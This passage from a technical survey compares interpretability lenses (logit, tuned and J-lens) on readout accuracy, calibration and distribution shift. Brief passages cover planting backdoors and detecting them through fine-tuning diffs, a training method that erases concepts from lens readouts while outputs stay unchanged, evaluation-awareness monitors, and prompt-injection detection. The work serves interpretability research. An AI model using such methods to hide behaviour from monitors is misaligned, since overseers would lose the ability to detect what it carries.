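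Zahedi and colleagues asked Gemma questions that it answered step by step. They checked whether the logit lens or the J-lens ranked the final answer first anywhere in the prompt, before the reasoning began, and did the same for a plausible wrong answer as a control. On questions that require recalling one fact, the right answer came first in 89 percent of cases with the logit lens and 92 percent with the J-lens, and the wrong one in at most 5 percent. On puzzles about putting objects in order, the right answer came first in only 7 and 5 percent of cases, respectively, and the wrong one in 16 to 20 percent. Without the control, the few puzzles where the right answer came first would have looked like evidence that the model had the answer before it began reasoning.

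Pass@k has no such control. It counts misses but not false positives, so a lens that filled its lists with plausible concepts would score lower only when they pushed the right one out of the top k. A narrower test by Zahedi and colleagues did look for false positives, and its results are encouraging. On questions about the capital of the state containing a given city, the J-lens had the right state among its top five tokens at the city's name from a median of layer 7, compared with layer 22 for the logit lens. Neither lens ever had a state from another question in its top five at that position.

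### Causal strength and correct labels

A direction can also have a large effect on the output and carry the wrong label. In the notation used earlier for the Jacobian's separate channels, Ostrow and colleagues write the J-lens's direction for a token with unembedding row $w$ as

$$J_\ell^\top w=\sum_k\sigma_k\,(u_k\cdot w)\,v_k$$

If one channel is much stronger than the others, the directions for "spider", "rice" and most other words lie close to $v_1$ or $-v_1$. Ablating any of them would then change the output by a similar amount. A large ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that "spider" is the right name for what the direction carries, unless ablating an unrelated word's direction has a much smaller effect.

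Tests with J-lens directions show that a model may not use content that is readable in its activations, and that it can also use content that isn't readable. The Gemma examples come from Zahedi and colleagues, and the Sonnet 4.5 examples from Gurnee and colleagues.

| Information | Does the J-lens show it? | Does the model use it there? |
|---|---|---|
| State, at the city's name (Gemma) | Yes, from layer 7 | Yes: swapping it gives the new state's capital in 92% of pairs |
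| State, at the last token (Gemma) | Yes, from layer 23 | Rarely as a step: the same swap works in at most 8% |
| Word whose opposite the model must give, at that word (Gemma) | Not early on: ranked about 200th at layer 4 | Yes: swaps fail, but copying in the whole activation for another word works in 80% |
| Language of a Spanish passage, while continuing it (Sonnet 4.5) | Yes | Apparently not: after a swap to French, the model still writes Spanish |
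| Length of a line, while deciding where to break it (Sonnet 4.5) | No | Yes, in some other form: the model breaks lines at about the right place |

In a question about Dallas, swapping "Texas" for "California" at the last token made the model answer "California" instead of "Sacramento". Later layers used the word there as a possible answer rather than as a step towards one. By the definition used for faithfulness to the contents, "Texas" was probably a correct readout both at the last token and at the city's name, although only the activation at the city's name led to the capital.

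### An independent comparison on Minerva-7B

A small test on another model partly supports the J-lens's advantage in reading. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) studied Minerva-7B-Instruct, a model trained mainly on Italian and English. They combined 25 facts with five ways of planting a falsehood, such as asking for the population of "London, capital of France". The model answered 29 of the 125 prompts wrongly. For each error, they checked whether the true word ("Paris" in the example) appeared among a lens's top ten tokens.

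| Depth | J-lens finds it | Logit lens finds it | Only the J-lens | Only the logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–35% | 14 | 12 | 6 | 4 |
| 35–61% | 23 | 20 | 4 | 1 |
| 61–94% | 25 | 21 | 4 | 0 |
| 94–100% | 17 | 15 | 2 | 0 |

Davide and Collovà interpret the early-layer disagreements, which go both ways, as noise, and the disagreements at 61 to 94 percent of depth, which all favour one lens, as a real advantage for that lens. The pattern fits Gurnee and colleagues' account of early layers, but four cases are very few. If the two lenses were equally good, four independent disagreements would all favour the same lens one time in eight (the reported $p=0.125$).

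The four cases also depend on the cut-off. In each, the true word ranked eighth or ninth with the J-lens and between 17th and 21st with the logit lens, so a reader who scanned a longer list would have found it with either. If Davide and Collovà had counted the top 25 tokens instead of the top ten, the J-lens would still have found 25 cases and the logit lens at least as many.

Finding "Paris" also doesn't prove that the model represented it as the true answer and suppressed it. The prompt mentions the capital of France, which could raise the rank of "Paris" whether or not the model had detected the error. Davide and Collovà found that a simple classifier wrongly flagged 4 or 5 of 20 prompts without a falsehood, depending on the layer. They didn't count false positives for the lenses because a lens gives a rank, not a decision. But the top-ten rule turns the rank into a decision, so they could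 have counted how often "Madrid" entered the top ten for the question about France.

The J-lens's advantage disappeared in the ablation test. Removing the direction for the planted falsehood restored the true word in 13 of 25 cases with the J-lens and 12 with the logit lens, as judged by an automatic text match. Human annotators accepted 11 of the J-lens corrections. Removing a random direction or an unrelated word's direction corrected none. This needn't contradict the twofold difference on Sonnet 4.5. Davide and Collovà edited only the layers from 61 to 94 percent of depth, a range in which Gurnee and colleagues found the two lenses converging. They also counted restored answers, whereas Gurnee and colleagues measured how much the whole output changed.

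### What would settle it for a given use

Comparing next-token agreement on new text is enough to choose a lens for forecasting the output. The tuned lens has the highest agreement on Sonnet 4.5.

An auditor looking for unstated steps instead needs evidence that a lens shows more correct concepts at the same rate of false ones. Researchers could write matched prompts, half of which require "spider" as a middle step and half "ant", fix the layer, the position and the length of the list before looking at the results, and count how often each lens shows "spider" on each half. If the J-lens still led, it would be the better choice for finding such steps. If the logit lens matched it with a slightly longer list and no more false hits, as it might have done on Minerva, the choice would hardly matter at those layers. The test needn't be very large, since six disagreements that all favoured one lens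 would give $p=0.03$. At Minerva's rate of four disagreements in 29 errors, finding six would take about 44 errors.

The natural comparison for an edit is the effect of copying in the whole activation from another prompt. Swaps with J-lens directions achieved 79 percent of that effect on capitals in Gemma and 62 percent on which company makes a product, but almost none on antonyms and translations.

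A monitor has to be right about both the cases it flags and those it lets pass. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* measured this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, where chance is 0.5. The J-lens's median AUC over four benchmarks was 0.531 with the word groups that Anthropic had used and 0.717 with an extended list. On the hardest benchmark, the AUC was near chance even with the extended list, at 0.516. Changing only the words turned a nearly useless monitor into a moderately good one, so a comparison of lenses for this use has to give each lens the same word list or an equal chance to choose its own.

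## Does the size of the shift predict a bad readout?

An auditor who has one readout and no correct answer to check it against would want a warning when the activation is too different from the decoder's training activations for the readout to be trusted. The distance between activations is a natural candidate because measuring it requires no labels. The domain-adaptation bound also contains a distance, but it gives only an upper limit on the error, and its last term requires labels. Larger shifts tend to go with worse readouts when whole layers are compared, but the evidence for single activations is thin, and some of it suggests the opposite.

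### Moving a translator to another layer

Belrose and colleagues ran the most direct test. They took a translator trained for one layer, applied it to another layer of the same model, and measured how much the loss rose. If $L(a,b)$ is the cross-entropy loss of layer $a$'s translator on layer $b$'s activations, the transfer penalty is

$$P(a\to b)=L(a,b)-L(a,a)$$

On Pythia 12B, the penalties for reading one layer with another layer's translator were mostly low, especially between neighbouring layers. The logit lens is a special case of such a transfer, because it reads an earlier layer with the final layer's translator, which is the identity.

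To measure the shift, they compared covariance matrices. A layer's covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. The similarity of two layers is

$$\frac{\langle\Sigma_a,\Sigma_b\rangle_F}{\|\Sigma_a\|_F\,\|\Sigma_b\|_F}$$

where the numerator multiplies matching entries and adds up the products. The result is 1 when one matrix is a multiple of the other, so a change in overall scale doesn't count as a shift. The Spearman correlation between similarity and penalty was −0.78, meaning that translators usually transferred well between layers with similar covariances.

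This correlation is strong, but both quantities depend on how many layers separate the pair, so that number alone might predict the penalty about as well.

The similarity also has a single value for each pair of layers, so it can't distinguish good readouts at layer 5 from bad ones, though it could be a reason not to use the logit lens there. The loss measures how good the predictions are, so a high penalty doesn't show that readouts describe the activations' contents less accurately.

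### Two coordinates that dominate the comparison

The two very high-variance coordinates that appear at layer 4 of Pythia 12B largely determine the similarity. Suppose the 5,120 coordinates of an activation vary independently with variance 1 at one layer, and a second layer differs only in that two of them have variance 10,000. The similarity is then about 0.025, although the other 5,118 coordinates have the same variance at both layers. If both layers have the two large coordinates, the similarity is close to 1 however much the rest differ.

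Belrose and colleagues found a smooth drift with depth after they removed the two coordinates. If the −0.78 figure includes those coordinates, part of it may just reflect which layers have the outliers.

Translators transferred worse from layers with the outliers to layers without them than in the opposite direction. One likely reason is that a translator can use a large, steady coordinate as a constant. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) cites earlier work in which outlier coordinates in the last layer added a constant amount to the scores of frequent tokens. For example, if such a coordinate averages 100, a translator might use it to add 3 to the score of "the". At a layer where the coordinate is near zero, the translator no longer adds the 3, and the odds of "the" fall by a factor of about 20.

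A translator trained without the outlier coordinate never learned to depend on it. Because its training starts from the identity map, it probably passes that coordinate on almost unchanged, which is about right if the final layer has the same outlier.

The definition of the penalty may also contribute. In Pythia 12B, the layers with outliers come after the layers without them, and early layers give worse predictions even with their own translators. Suppose the best possible loss is 5 nats at layer 3 and 3 nats at layer 20. Moving layer 20's translator to layer 3 then gives a penalty of at least 2 nats, even if the two layers use identical coordinates. In the other direction, the penalty can be as low as −2 nats. Subtracting $L(b,b)$ instead of $L(a,a)$ would remove this effect and leave only the extra loss from using the wrong translator.

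### From LLaMA to Vicuna

Activations at the layer a lens was fitted to can also differ from those it was trained on, because the text or the model has changed. Belrose and colleagues tested a change of model with Vicuna 13B, a chat model made by fine-tuning LLaMA 13B. They combined the translators from a lens trained on LLaMA with Vicuna's own unembedding, and compared the result with a lens trained on Vicuna. Both lenses were trained on text from RedPajama, an open replica of LLaMA's training data.

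On RedPajama, the copied lens's KL divergence from Vicuna's output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher. On a set of Anthropic's chat dialogues, the two lenses did not differ significantly. The copied lens also did much better than the logit lens.

At roughly four bytes per token, 0.3 bits per byte is about 1.2 bits per token, which isn't negligible. An average also hides rare failures, which matters more to auditors. If the copied lens were 10 bits worse at one position in 10,000, the average would rise by only 0.001 bits per token, and the behaviour an auditor is looking for may be that rare.

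*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* comes closer to testing this. It plants backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B and decodes the resulting weight changes with a J++-lens fitted to the original model. A word naming the hidden behaviour appeared in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings, so the lens could still detect something that fine-tuning had added.

Decoding differences in activations was less robust. When training also penalised the backdoored model for differing from the original on ordinary prompts, the word fell far down the lists decoded from those differences. The smaller shift made the backdoor harder to find without making the readouts more trustworthy.

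### How unusual is one activation?

The standard score for a single activation is the Mahalanobis distance,

$$D(h)=\sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of a reference set. With one coordinate, this is the number of standard deviations from the mean. With many, it measures every direction against its own normal variation, so coordinates with enormous variance don't dominate as they do in the covariance comparison. If the reference activations are normally distributed, their log density is a constant minus $D^2/2$, and a larger distance means a rarer activation.

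The distance can show that a constant is missing from the activation. Suppose one component is always about 5, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a lens uses it as a fixed offset. Setting that component to zero moves it by 50 standard deviations and adds about 2,500 to $D^2$. For normally distributed activations with 1,600 components, $D^2$ averages 1,600 with a standard deviation of about 57, so the increase would be easy to see.

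An abnormal amount of one concept is harder to detect. If the "spider" component is 10 standard deviations above its mean, $D^2$ rises by only about 100, less than twice its usual spread. $D^2$ is a sum over 1,600 directions, so ordinary variation in the others can hide an extreme value in the one that determines the readout.

The distance also measures different things depending on the reference set. For the logit lens, the obvious reference is the final layer's activations, since the unembedding was trained on them. But nearly every activation from an early layer may be far from these, and a detector that flags all of them doesn't help anyone choose between readouts. If the reference activations come from the same layer as the one being read, a large distance indicates an unusual input instead, and doesn't show whether the lens works on normal ones.

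Belrose and colleagues' prompt-injection experiment shows this second use. As a baseline for the tuned lens, they used an existing variant of the Mahalanobis distance at the middle layer. It separated attacked prompts from normal ones perfectly on six of nine tasks. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, its AUC was only 0.57, although the attack lowered the model's accuracy from 43.5 to 24.7 percent. The AUC measures how well the distance detects attacked prompts, so even a perfect score doesn't show which readouts were wrong.

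### Attention sinks

Some positions are easy to recognise as abnormal. Many attention heads direct much of their attention to one uninformative early token, called an attention sink, when no other token is more relevant. Activations at attention sinks often contain a few very large coordinates. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that these coordinates can exceed typical values by several orders of magnitude but occur at only a few tokens.

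The sink is usually the first position, whatever word is there. *How Attention Sinks Emerge in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this to the rule that a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The first token can therefore attend only to itself, and two layers use this difference to give it a fixed vector with a very large norm.

Normalisation turns an activation with an unusually large norm into a vector that has only a few large entries and barely changes from text to text. Its logit lens readout should therefore barely change either, so an auditor should ignore it. A threshold on the activation's norm is enough to find these positions.

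Sinks also affect the fitting of a J-lens. Many models normalise an activation by dividing it by its root mean square $r$, and the derivative of that operation is

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{norm}(h)}{\partial h}=\frac1r\left(I-\frac{hh^\top}{\|h\|^2}\right)$$

*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) points out the factor $1/r$. If $r$ is a hundred times larger than usual, a small change to the activation has a hundredth of its usual effect on what the next layer computes. The residual stream still carries the change forward, so the Jacobian at that position is close to the identity and contains little information about how later layers use the activation.

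*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* explains that the published fitting code skips the first 16 positions of each prompt for this reason. Early positions would otherwise count heavily, because the code adds up effects on all later positions. In a prompt of 128 tokens, the first 16 positions make up an eighth of the text but 23 percent of the position pairs (1,928 of 8,256).

Leaving out the first several tokens may matter little in practice. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports no meaningful improvement from doing so on Claude Sonnet 4.5. One reason may be that derivatives at sinks are weak, so including them adds a nearly fixed matrix with a small weight, which changes the average little.

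Outliers that dominate a layer's statistics may also be absent where a researcher takes a readout. In Llama-3.1, a single coordinate accounts for 32 percent of the variance of the residual stream. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) considered whether this outlier had contaminated all the geometric measurements on that model, but it was absent at the token position where the model's type of response is determined. A layer-wide covariance would have misrepresented activations at that position, so the reference set should come from the same kind of position as the activation being read.

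### Does distance predict error?

No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether an activation's distance from a reference set predicts an error in its lens readout. The closest evidence comes from research on whether editing an activation misleads the researcher when the edit moves it off its natural distribution.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, showed that common editing methods often move activations in this way. Some of these moves are harmless. If $W$ is the next matrix to process the activation and $Wv=0$, then

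$$W(h+v)=Wh+Wv=Wh$$

and adding any amount of $v$ leaves the result unchanged. Other moves are "pernicious", because they activate pathways in the model that natural text never uses. The edit may then produce the expected answer through the wrong mechanism.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether distance can separate the two. They planted hidden pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every natural test prompt, and the researchers could switch them off to see which edits depended on them. They then scored 1.4 million edits on several distance measures.

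In one task, the model had to choose between "he" and "she". Among edits that produced the intended answer, distance to the nearest natural activation had an AUC of 0.21 to 0.46 for identifying those that relied on a planted pathway, which is worse than chance. These misleading edits were, if anything, closer to natural activations than the sound ones. The AUC for this distance did not exceed 0.62 on any task. Mahalanobis distance was inconsistent, with an AUC of 0.82 in one GPT-2 setting and 0.32 in one Qwen2.5-7B setting.

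Liu and Chen got better results by testing what happens after the edit. They restricted later units to the values those units take on natural prompts with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. The test's AUC was 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual units outside their normal range. It fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models when every unit stayed within its range and only the combination of values was unnatural.

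These results carry over only partly to lenses. An auditor usually reads natural activations, not edited ones, and the logit lens has no hidden pathways because it is just a normalisation and one matrix. An activation oracle could have hidden pathways because it is a whole language model, so for oracles these results are a serious reason to doubt that the size of the shift at the input would reveal a bad answer.

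Local distances are also hard to estimate. Mackey and colleagues used a point's nearest neighbours to estimate the directions in which activations naturally vary around it. The estimates were noisy even in a small network with 16-dimensional activations, where the researchers knew the right answer. In a large model, the method would need an impractical number of stored activations.

Scores taken from the readout itself may work better than distances. In *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) define the "loudness" of a word list as the log of the total probability that the J-lens gives to its words. They measured the loudness of direction words in two models reasoning about how to move through a grid. They also trained separate classifiers to predict, from single activations, which of four moves the model would choose if it had to answer at that point.

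In GPT-OSS-20B, a linear classifier trained at random positions was right 75 percent of the time at the loudest positions and 66 percent at random ones (chance was 25 percent). Louder positions still gave better accuracy after the researchers removed the positions where the model wrote a direction word and the two tokens on either side. As a control, they tested loudness about the grid's layout, which did not predict how well the classifiers recovered the direction.

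But the J-lens itself could hardly identify the move. When Dimofte and colleagues used its highest-ranked of the four moves as the prediction, accuracy at the loudest layer was about 27 percent in GPT-OSS-20B and 33 percent in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A loud readout indicated that the activation carried information about direction, but the top-ranked move was nearly useless for determining which direction.

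A test of whether distance predicts failed readouts is still missing, but it would be easy to run. Researchers could take prompts with known intermediate steps, fix one layer and one kind of position, and check whether activations with failed readouts lie farther from the reference set than those with correct ones. Pooling layers would confound the comparison, because early layers differ from late ones in both distance and readout quality.

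### Large harmless shifts and small harmful ones

The simplest harmless shift for the logit lens and the J-lens is a change in the activation's length, which normalisation removes. If the reference mean is zero, tripling an activation triples its Mahalanobis distance, from a typical 40 to 120, but doesn't change any probability in the readout. A tuned lens's readout would change, because the constant it adds doesn't grow with the activation.

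Images are a less artificial case. Image activations differ greatly from text activations, but Krojer and colleagues found that a suitable decoder made most image patches readable.

Conversely, a lens can fail completely without any shift in the distribution of activations. We can extend the three-token example with a fourth token, D, whose unembedding row is $(0,-1)$. The final layer stores the four equally common tokens at $(4,0)$, $(0,4)$, $(-4,0)$ and $(0,-4)$. An early layer stores each token a quarter-turn anticlockwise from its final-layer position. The same four points then occur equally often at both layers, so the means, covariances and all other statistics of the activations are identical. At the early layer, the logit lens still returns the wrong token every time and assigns it a probability of about 96 percent.

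The J-lens would read this example correctly, but someone can make it fail too. Mackey and colleagues trained a small add-on to a model's weights that erased chosen concepts from the J-lens readout without changing the model's outputs. They proved that such a change is possible even if the activations stay the same, in which case a distance computed from the activations alone couldn't detect it.

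Correcting for the shift doesn't always fix a readout. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studies function vectors, which make a model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital, when added to its activations. In 14 combinations of task and model, these vectors worked but the logit lens couldn't decode the answer. Adding affine translators to the lens made the answer decodable in only one of the 14. With one Llama model, a function vector produced the right capital 88 percent of the time, but the lens decoded it in only 5.6 percent of cases, with or without translators.

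This is weaker evidence against a coordinate problem than it looks, because the translators used diagonal matrices. A diagonal matrix can rescale each coordinate but can't mix coordinates, so it couldn't undo even the quarter-turn. A full matrix might have closed more of the gaps.

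## What calibration checks and controls can show

The distance between activations doesn't reliably identify bad readouts, so researchers have to test a lens across many cases. Calibration checks compare the probabilities in its readouts with how often those readouts are right. In a control, researchers repeat an analysis where the result should disappear, for example on a model that lacks the hidden behaviour an auditor is looking for.

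### Right about what?

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70 percent of the days for which she gives a 70 percent chance of rain. For a lens, it is less obvious what counts as rain. When readouts give "eight" a probability of 0.7, a researcher can compare that number with:

- the final output, meaning the average probability that the model ends up giving to "eight" in these cases
- the true answer, meaning how often "eight" is correct
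- the activation's contents, meaning how often the activation carries "eight"

A lens can pass any one of these checks and fail the other two. Suppose a model answers questions about how many legs an animal has. Its final output always gives the top answer a probability of 0.9, but that answer is right only 60 percent of the time. Halfway through the model, the activation encodes the name of the right animal in 95 percent of cases and doesn't yet encode any number. Three lenses at that layer would give the following results.

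| Readout | Against the final output | Against the true answer | Against the contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's eventual answer, at 0.9 | Calibrated | Overconfident | Wrong: no number is there yet |
| The same answer, at 0.6 | Underconfident | Calibrated | Wrong: no number is there yet |
| The animal, at 0.95 | Wrong: the model outputs a number | Wrong: the answer is a number | Calibrated |

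A lens that reproduces a model's final output is calibrated against the truth only if the model is. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) argues from theory that models trained to predict text with a cross-entropy loss should be calibrated about the meaning of their answers. This holds for familiar kinds of question, provided the model can tell from the question alone how its answers will be distributed. The theory does not imply calibration after reinforcement learning, and it predicts that written reasoning before an answer can break the calibration. Auditors mostly study chat models that have been trained with reinforcement learning and write out their reasoning before answering. A tuned lens fitted to such a model could match its output perfectly and still be overconfident about the facts.

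Calibration against an activation's contents is the hardest to measure because it requires prompts where an intermediate step is known to be present and others where it is known to be absent. The layer-by-layer studies below all use the true answer as their reference instead.

### Expected calibration error

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort readouts into bins by confidence, normally the probability of the top token, and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

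$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of readouts in bin $m$ and $n$ is the total. Suppose a lens picks one of two answers to each of 100 questions.

| Confidence | Readouts | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 45 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

The ECE is $0.6\times0.15+0.4\times0.05=0.11$, so the stated confidence is off by 11 percentage points on average.

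A lens can have an ECE of zero and still be useless. *MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system whose outputs are right 70 percent of the time. An estimator that reports 0.7 for every output is perfectly calibrated but can't help anyone decide which outputs to trust. The calibrated but blind translator has the same fault, which shuffling reveals. If a researcher compares each readout with the final output from a different text, the blind translator does no worse than before, while a lens that uses its input should do much worse.

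The AUC reveals this fault too, because a constant estimator gives right and wrong answers the same confidence, which produces an AUC of 0.5. The two measures can also disagree on real data. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, tested the final-layer confidence of LLaMA3 on multiple-choice questions in 15 languages. By ECE, the confidence was better calibrated in Yoruba (8.2 percent) than in French (13.9 percent), but it separated right from wrong answers less well in Yoruba, with an AUC of 0.58 compared with 0.71 in French. The model got only 27.4 percent of the Yoruba questions right, when guessing among four options would give 25 percent.

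ECE also averages over different kinds of input. Suppose a lens has a confidence of 0.9 on equal numbers of questions about animals and planets, and is right on all of the animal questions but only 80 percent of the planet questions. The errors cancel and the ECE is zero. Because ECE scores only the top token, it also misses an intermediate step such as "spider" further down the list.

### Marginal token bias

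A cheaper check needs no labels. It is the comparison of average readouts with average outputs that Belrose and colleagues used to measure token bias:

$$\bar q_\ell(v)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[q_\ell(v\mid x)\big],\qquad \bar p(v)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[p(v\mid x)\big],\qquad \text{bias}_\ell=D_{\text{KL}}(\bar p\,\|\,\bar q_\ell)$$

The logit lens had a marginal token bias of 4 to 5 bits on GPT-Neo-2.7B, even when the decoder included the model's last layer. The tuned lens had a much lower bias.

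A lens would have a bias of 4 bits if, for example, it gave every token that the model outputs a sixteenth of the model's average probability for that token, and gave the remaining probability to tokens that the model never outputs. The KL divergence between individual readouts and the model's outputs must then average at least 4 bits, because averaging both sets of distributions over texts cannot increase the divergence between them.

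A lens that is calibrated against the final output for every token has zero bias. Calibration means that, among readouts giving token $v$ a probability of $q$, the model's final probability for $v$ averages $q$. Averaging over all readouts then gives $\bar p(v)=\bar q_\ell(v)$.

A lens with low bias can still give wrong readouts, because bias compares only the lens's average probabilities with those of the model's final output. Suppose the final output gives "red" a probability of 0.8 on half of all texts and 0.2 on the other half, while the lens gives it 0.2 on the first half and 0.8 on the second. Both averages are 0.5, so the bias is zero even though every readout is wrong.

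### What temperature can repair

Researchers often treat a concentrated readout as a reliable one. Entropy measures the concentration:

$$H(q)=-\sum_i q_i\log_2 q_i$$

The entropy of a readout is zero when one token has all the probability, and 15.6 bits when GPT-2's 50,257 tokens share it equally. In the three-token example, where the maximum is 1.58 bits, the logit lens's wrong readout of the early activation for A has an entropy of 0.26 bits. The correct readout, after the translator has turned the vector back, has 0.13 bits. Both look confident, and a sensible cut-off would accept both. High entropy is easier to interpret, because a nearly flat readout doesn't favor any token strongly enough to mislead anyone.

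Temperature scaling, the common fix for overconfidence, divides every score by the same positive number $T$ before the softmax. Researchers choose $T$ using cases where they know the right answer.

In the ECE example with 100 questions, setting $T=2$ lowers the confidence of the 60 most confident readouts from 0.9 to 0.75, which matches their accuracy. With two options, a confidence of 0.9 corresponds to a score gap of $\ln 9$, and 0.75 corresponds to $\ln 3$, which is half as large. The same setting lowers the confidence of the other 40 from 0.6 to 0.55, slightly further from their accuracy. Overall, the ECE falls from 0.11 to 0.04, but the lens still gives the same 100 answers, and the same 29 are wrong.

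Dividing by a positive number never changes which of two scores is larger, so temperature scaling never changes the ranking. A final normalisation that divides every score by the same length has no effect on the order either. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) makes this explicit for the J-lens, whose score for a token $w$ is

$$z_w=\frac{\langle d_\ell(w),\,h_\ell\rangle}{r(J_\ell h_\ell)}$$

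where $d_\ell(w)$ is the lens's direction for $w$. The divisor $r$ is the same for all tokens, so it acts as a separate temperature for each activation. A pass@k score, which depends only on ranks, is the same at any temperature.

Changing the temperature doesn't change the order of the tokens, so it can't repair a readout in the wrong coordinates. In the earlier four-token example, the logit lens was wrong every time with 96 percent confidence. Raising the temperature lowers that confidence towards 25 percent but leaves the accuracy at zero. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a high enough temperature could make such a lens nearly calibrated, but the probability would be spread so evenly that the readout would carry almost no information. Changing the order requires a correction that differs between tokens, such as a constant for each token that removes its bias, or a matrix.

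Temperature matters when researchers compare lenses by KL divergence. A lens that ranks tokens well but inflates their scores can have a higher divergence than one that ranks them poorly but gives flat scores. The comparison is fairer if researchers first fit a temperature for each lens on separate text.

### Calibration from layer to layer

Models may contain something like their own temperature setting. Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, cite research that links calibration to "entropy neurons" in the final layer and to the unembedding's null space, the set of directions that it ignores. Suppose such a neuron adds a vector $n$ with $W_U n=0$. Leaving aside the learned rescaling of coordinates in the final normalisation, the scores become

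$$\frac{W_U(h+n)}{r(h+n)}=\frac{W_U h}{r(h+n)}$$

If $n$ makes the activation longer, $r$ grows and every score shrinks by the same factor, which leaves the ranking unchanged but makes the model less confident. A logit lens applied before this step leaves out the adjustment, so it can look overconfident in late layers even where its top token is correct.

Joshi and colleagues used the logit lens on several open models and found that late layers correct the models' confidence on multiple-choice questions. Singh, Goyal and Sharma looked for the same pattern in fake-news detection in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026). They asked three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters whether news articles were real or fake. The models answered A or B, and the letter that meant "real" varied at random between articles.

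In the 32-layer models, the top readout's accuracy was near zero until about layer 22, although guessing between A and B would have given about 50 percent. In the middle layers, the top token was often an ordinary word, neither A nor B, so low accuracy there means that the lens returned no answer, not that the model favoured the wrong one. In the upper layers, confidence rose above accuracy and then came down again. LLaMA-3-8B finished with 86.9 percent accuracy and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.016 on one dataset, but with 59.6 percent and 0.173 on a harder one.

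ECE can be misleading in the middle layers. If the top token has a probability of 0.02 and is never an answer letter, the ECE is 0.02, which is better than eight of the nine final-layer results in the study. Singh and colleagues also computed confidence from A and B alone, rescaled to add up to one. This excludes ordinary words but forces a choice between A and B even when the activation holds nothing relevant. A lens whose confidence stayed just above 50 percent and that was right half the time would look well calibrated.

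The same study contains a clean case of calibration against the output without calibration against the truth. Singh and colleagues tested the models on articles rewritten in the style of other publications, with the facts unchanged. For LLaMA-3-8B on the easier dataset, the average ECE over four rewritten sets was 0.319 higher than on the originals, and accuracy on the worst set fell to 37.1 percent. At the final layer the logit lens is the model's output, so its divergence from that output is zero on original and rewritten articles alike. (The rewritten articles may simply be unfamiliar text on which the models would do badly at any task, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge.)

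Zhou and colleagues define confidence differently. At each layer, they take the probability that the unembedding gives to the answer the model finally chooses, $\hat y_L$, and compare it with whether that answer is correct:

$$\text{Conf}_\ell(x)=\big[\text{softmax}(W_U h_\ell)\big]_{\hat y_L}$$

As written, the formula leaves out the final normalisation, in which case an activation's length would also affect its confidence.

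At the final layer, LLaMA3's expected calibration error was 4.6 percent in English and averaged 23.1 percent in other languages. English calibration improved steadily through the final layer. Calibration in many other languages was best earlier, from about layer 24 of 32 in LLaMA3 and layer 26 of 32 in Aya, a model built for multilingual use, and then worsened. Most non-English languages showed this pattern in all eight model families tested and in a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the final layers adapt to English output, to the detriment of other languages.

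Their measure allows a simpler explanation, because it follows one token through the layers whether or not an intermediate layer ranks that token first. Confidence in the eventual answer tends to start near zero and rise. If it ends above the accuracy, it must cross the accuracy at some point, and the ECE may be small near that crossing even if the layer separates right answers from wrong ones no better than the last layer does. This could account for part of the result in Aya, which is overconfident at the last layer. It fits LLaMA3 less well, because LLaMA3 is underconfident outside English. Such a crossing does not improve the AUC, so computing the AUC at every layer would help to decide between the explanations.

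Readouts can also help predict errors even when many of them are unintelligible. Subramani and colleagues applied the logit lens to every layer while Llama models wrote tool calls, which are commands to outside software. In Llama3-8B-Instruct, the text decoded from layers 5 and 15 looked random, while the text from layer 25 contained relevant words. The researchers measured how similar each layer's text was to the final tool call. They then trained a classifier to predict whether the call was correct from these similarities and the model's own confidence.

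For Llama3-8B-Instruct, smoothed ECE fell from 0.184 for the model's raw confidence to 0.040 for an estimate that used intermediate layers. Recalibrating the raw confidence alone did just as well (0.039). The intermediate readouts did improve the average benefit of using the estimate to decide whether to run a tool call, which rose from 0.118 to 0.144. So they added information about which calls to trust that wasn't reflected in the calibration error.

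*On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* used the tuned lens to follow the probability of the final token through the layers of 5 models on 12 datasets. The paths for certain and uncertain outputs were largely the same, so a smooth path does not mean that the output is certain.

### Common tokens and an empty victory

In the small GPT-2 replication, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens. The experimenter, a self-described beginner, first checked the code. Replacing the J-lens's matrix with the identity matrix reproduced the logit lens exactly, and the computed derivatives agreed with the effects of small direct changes to the activations.

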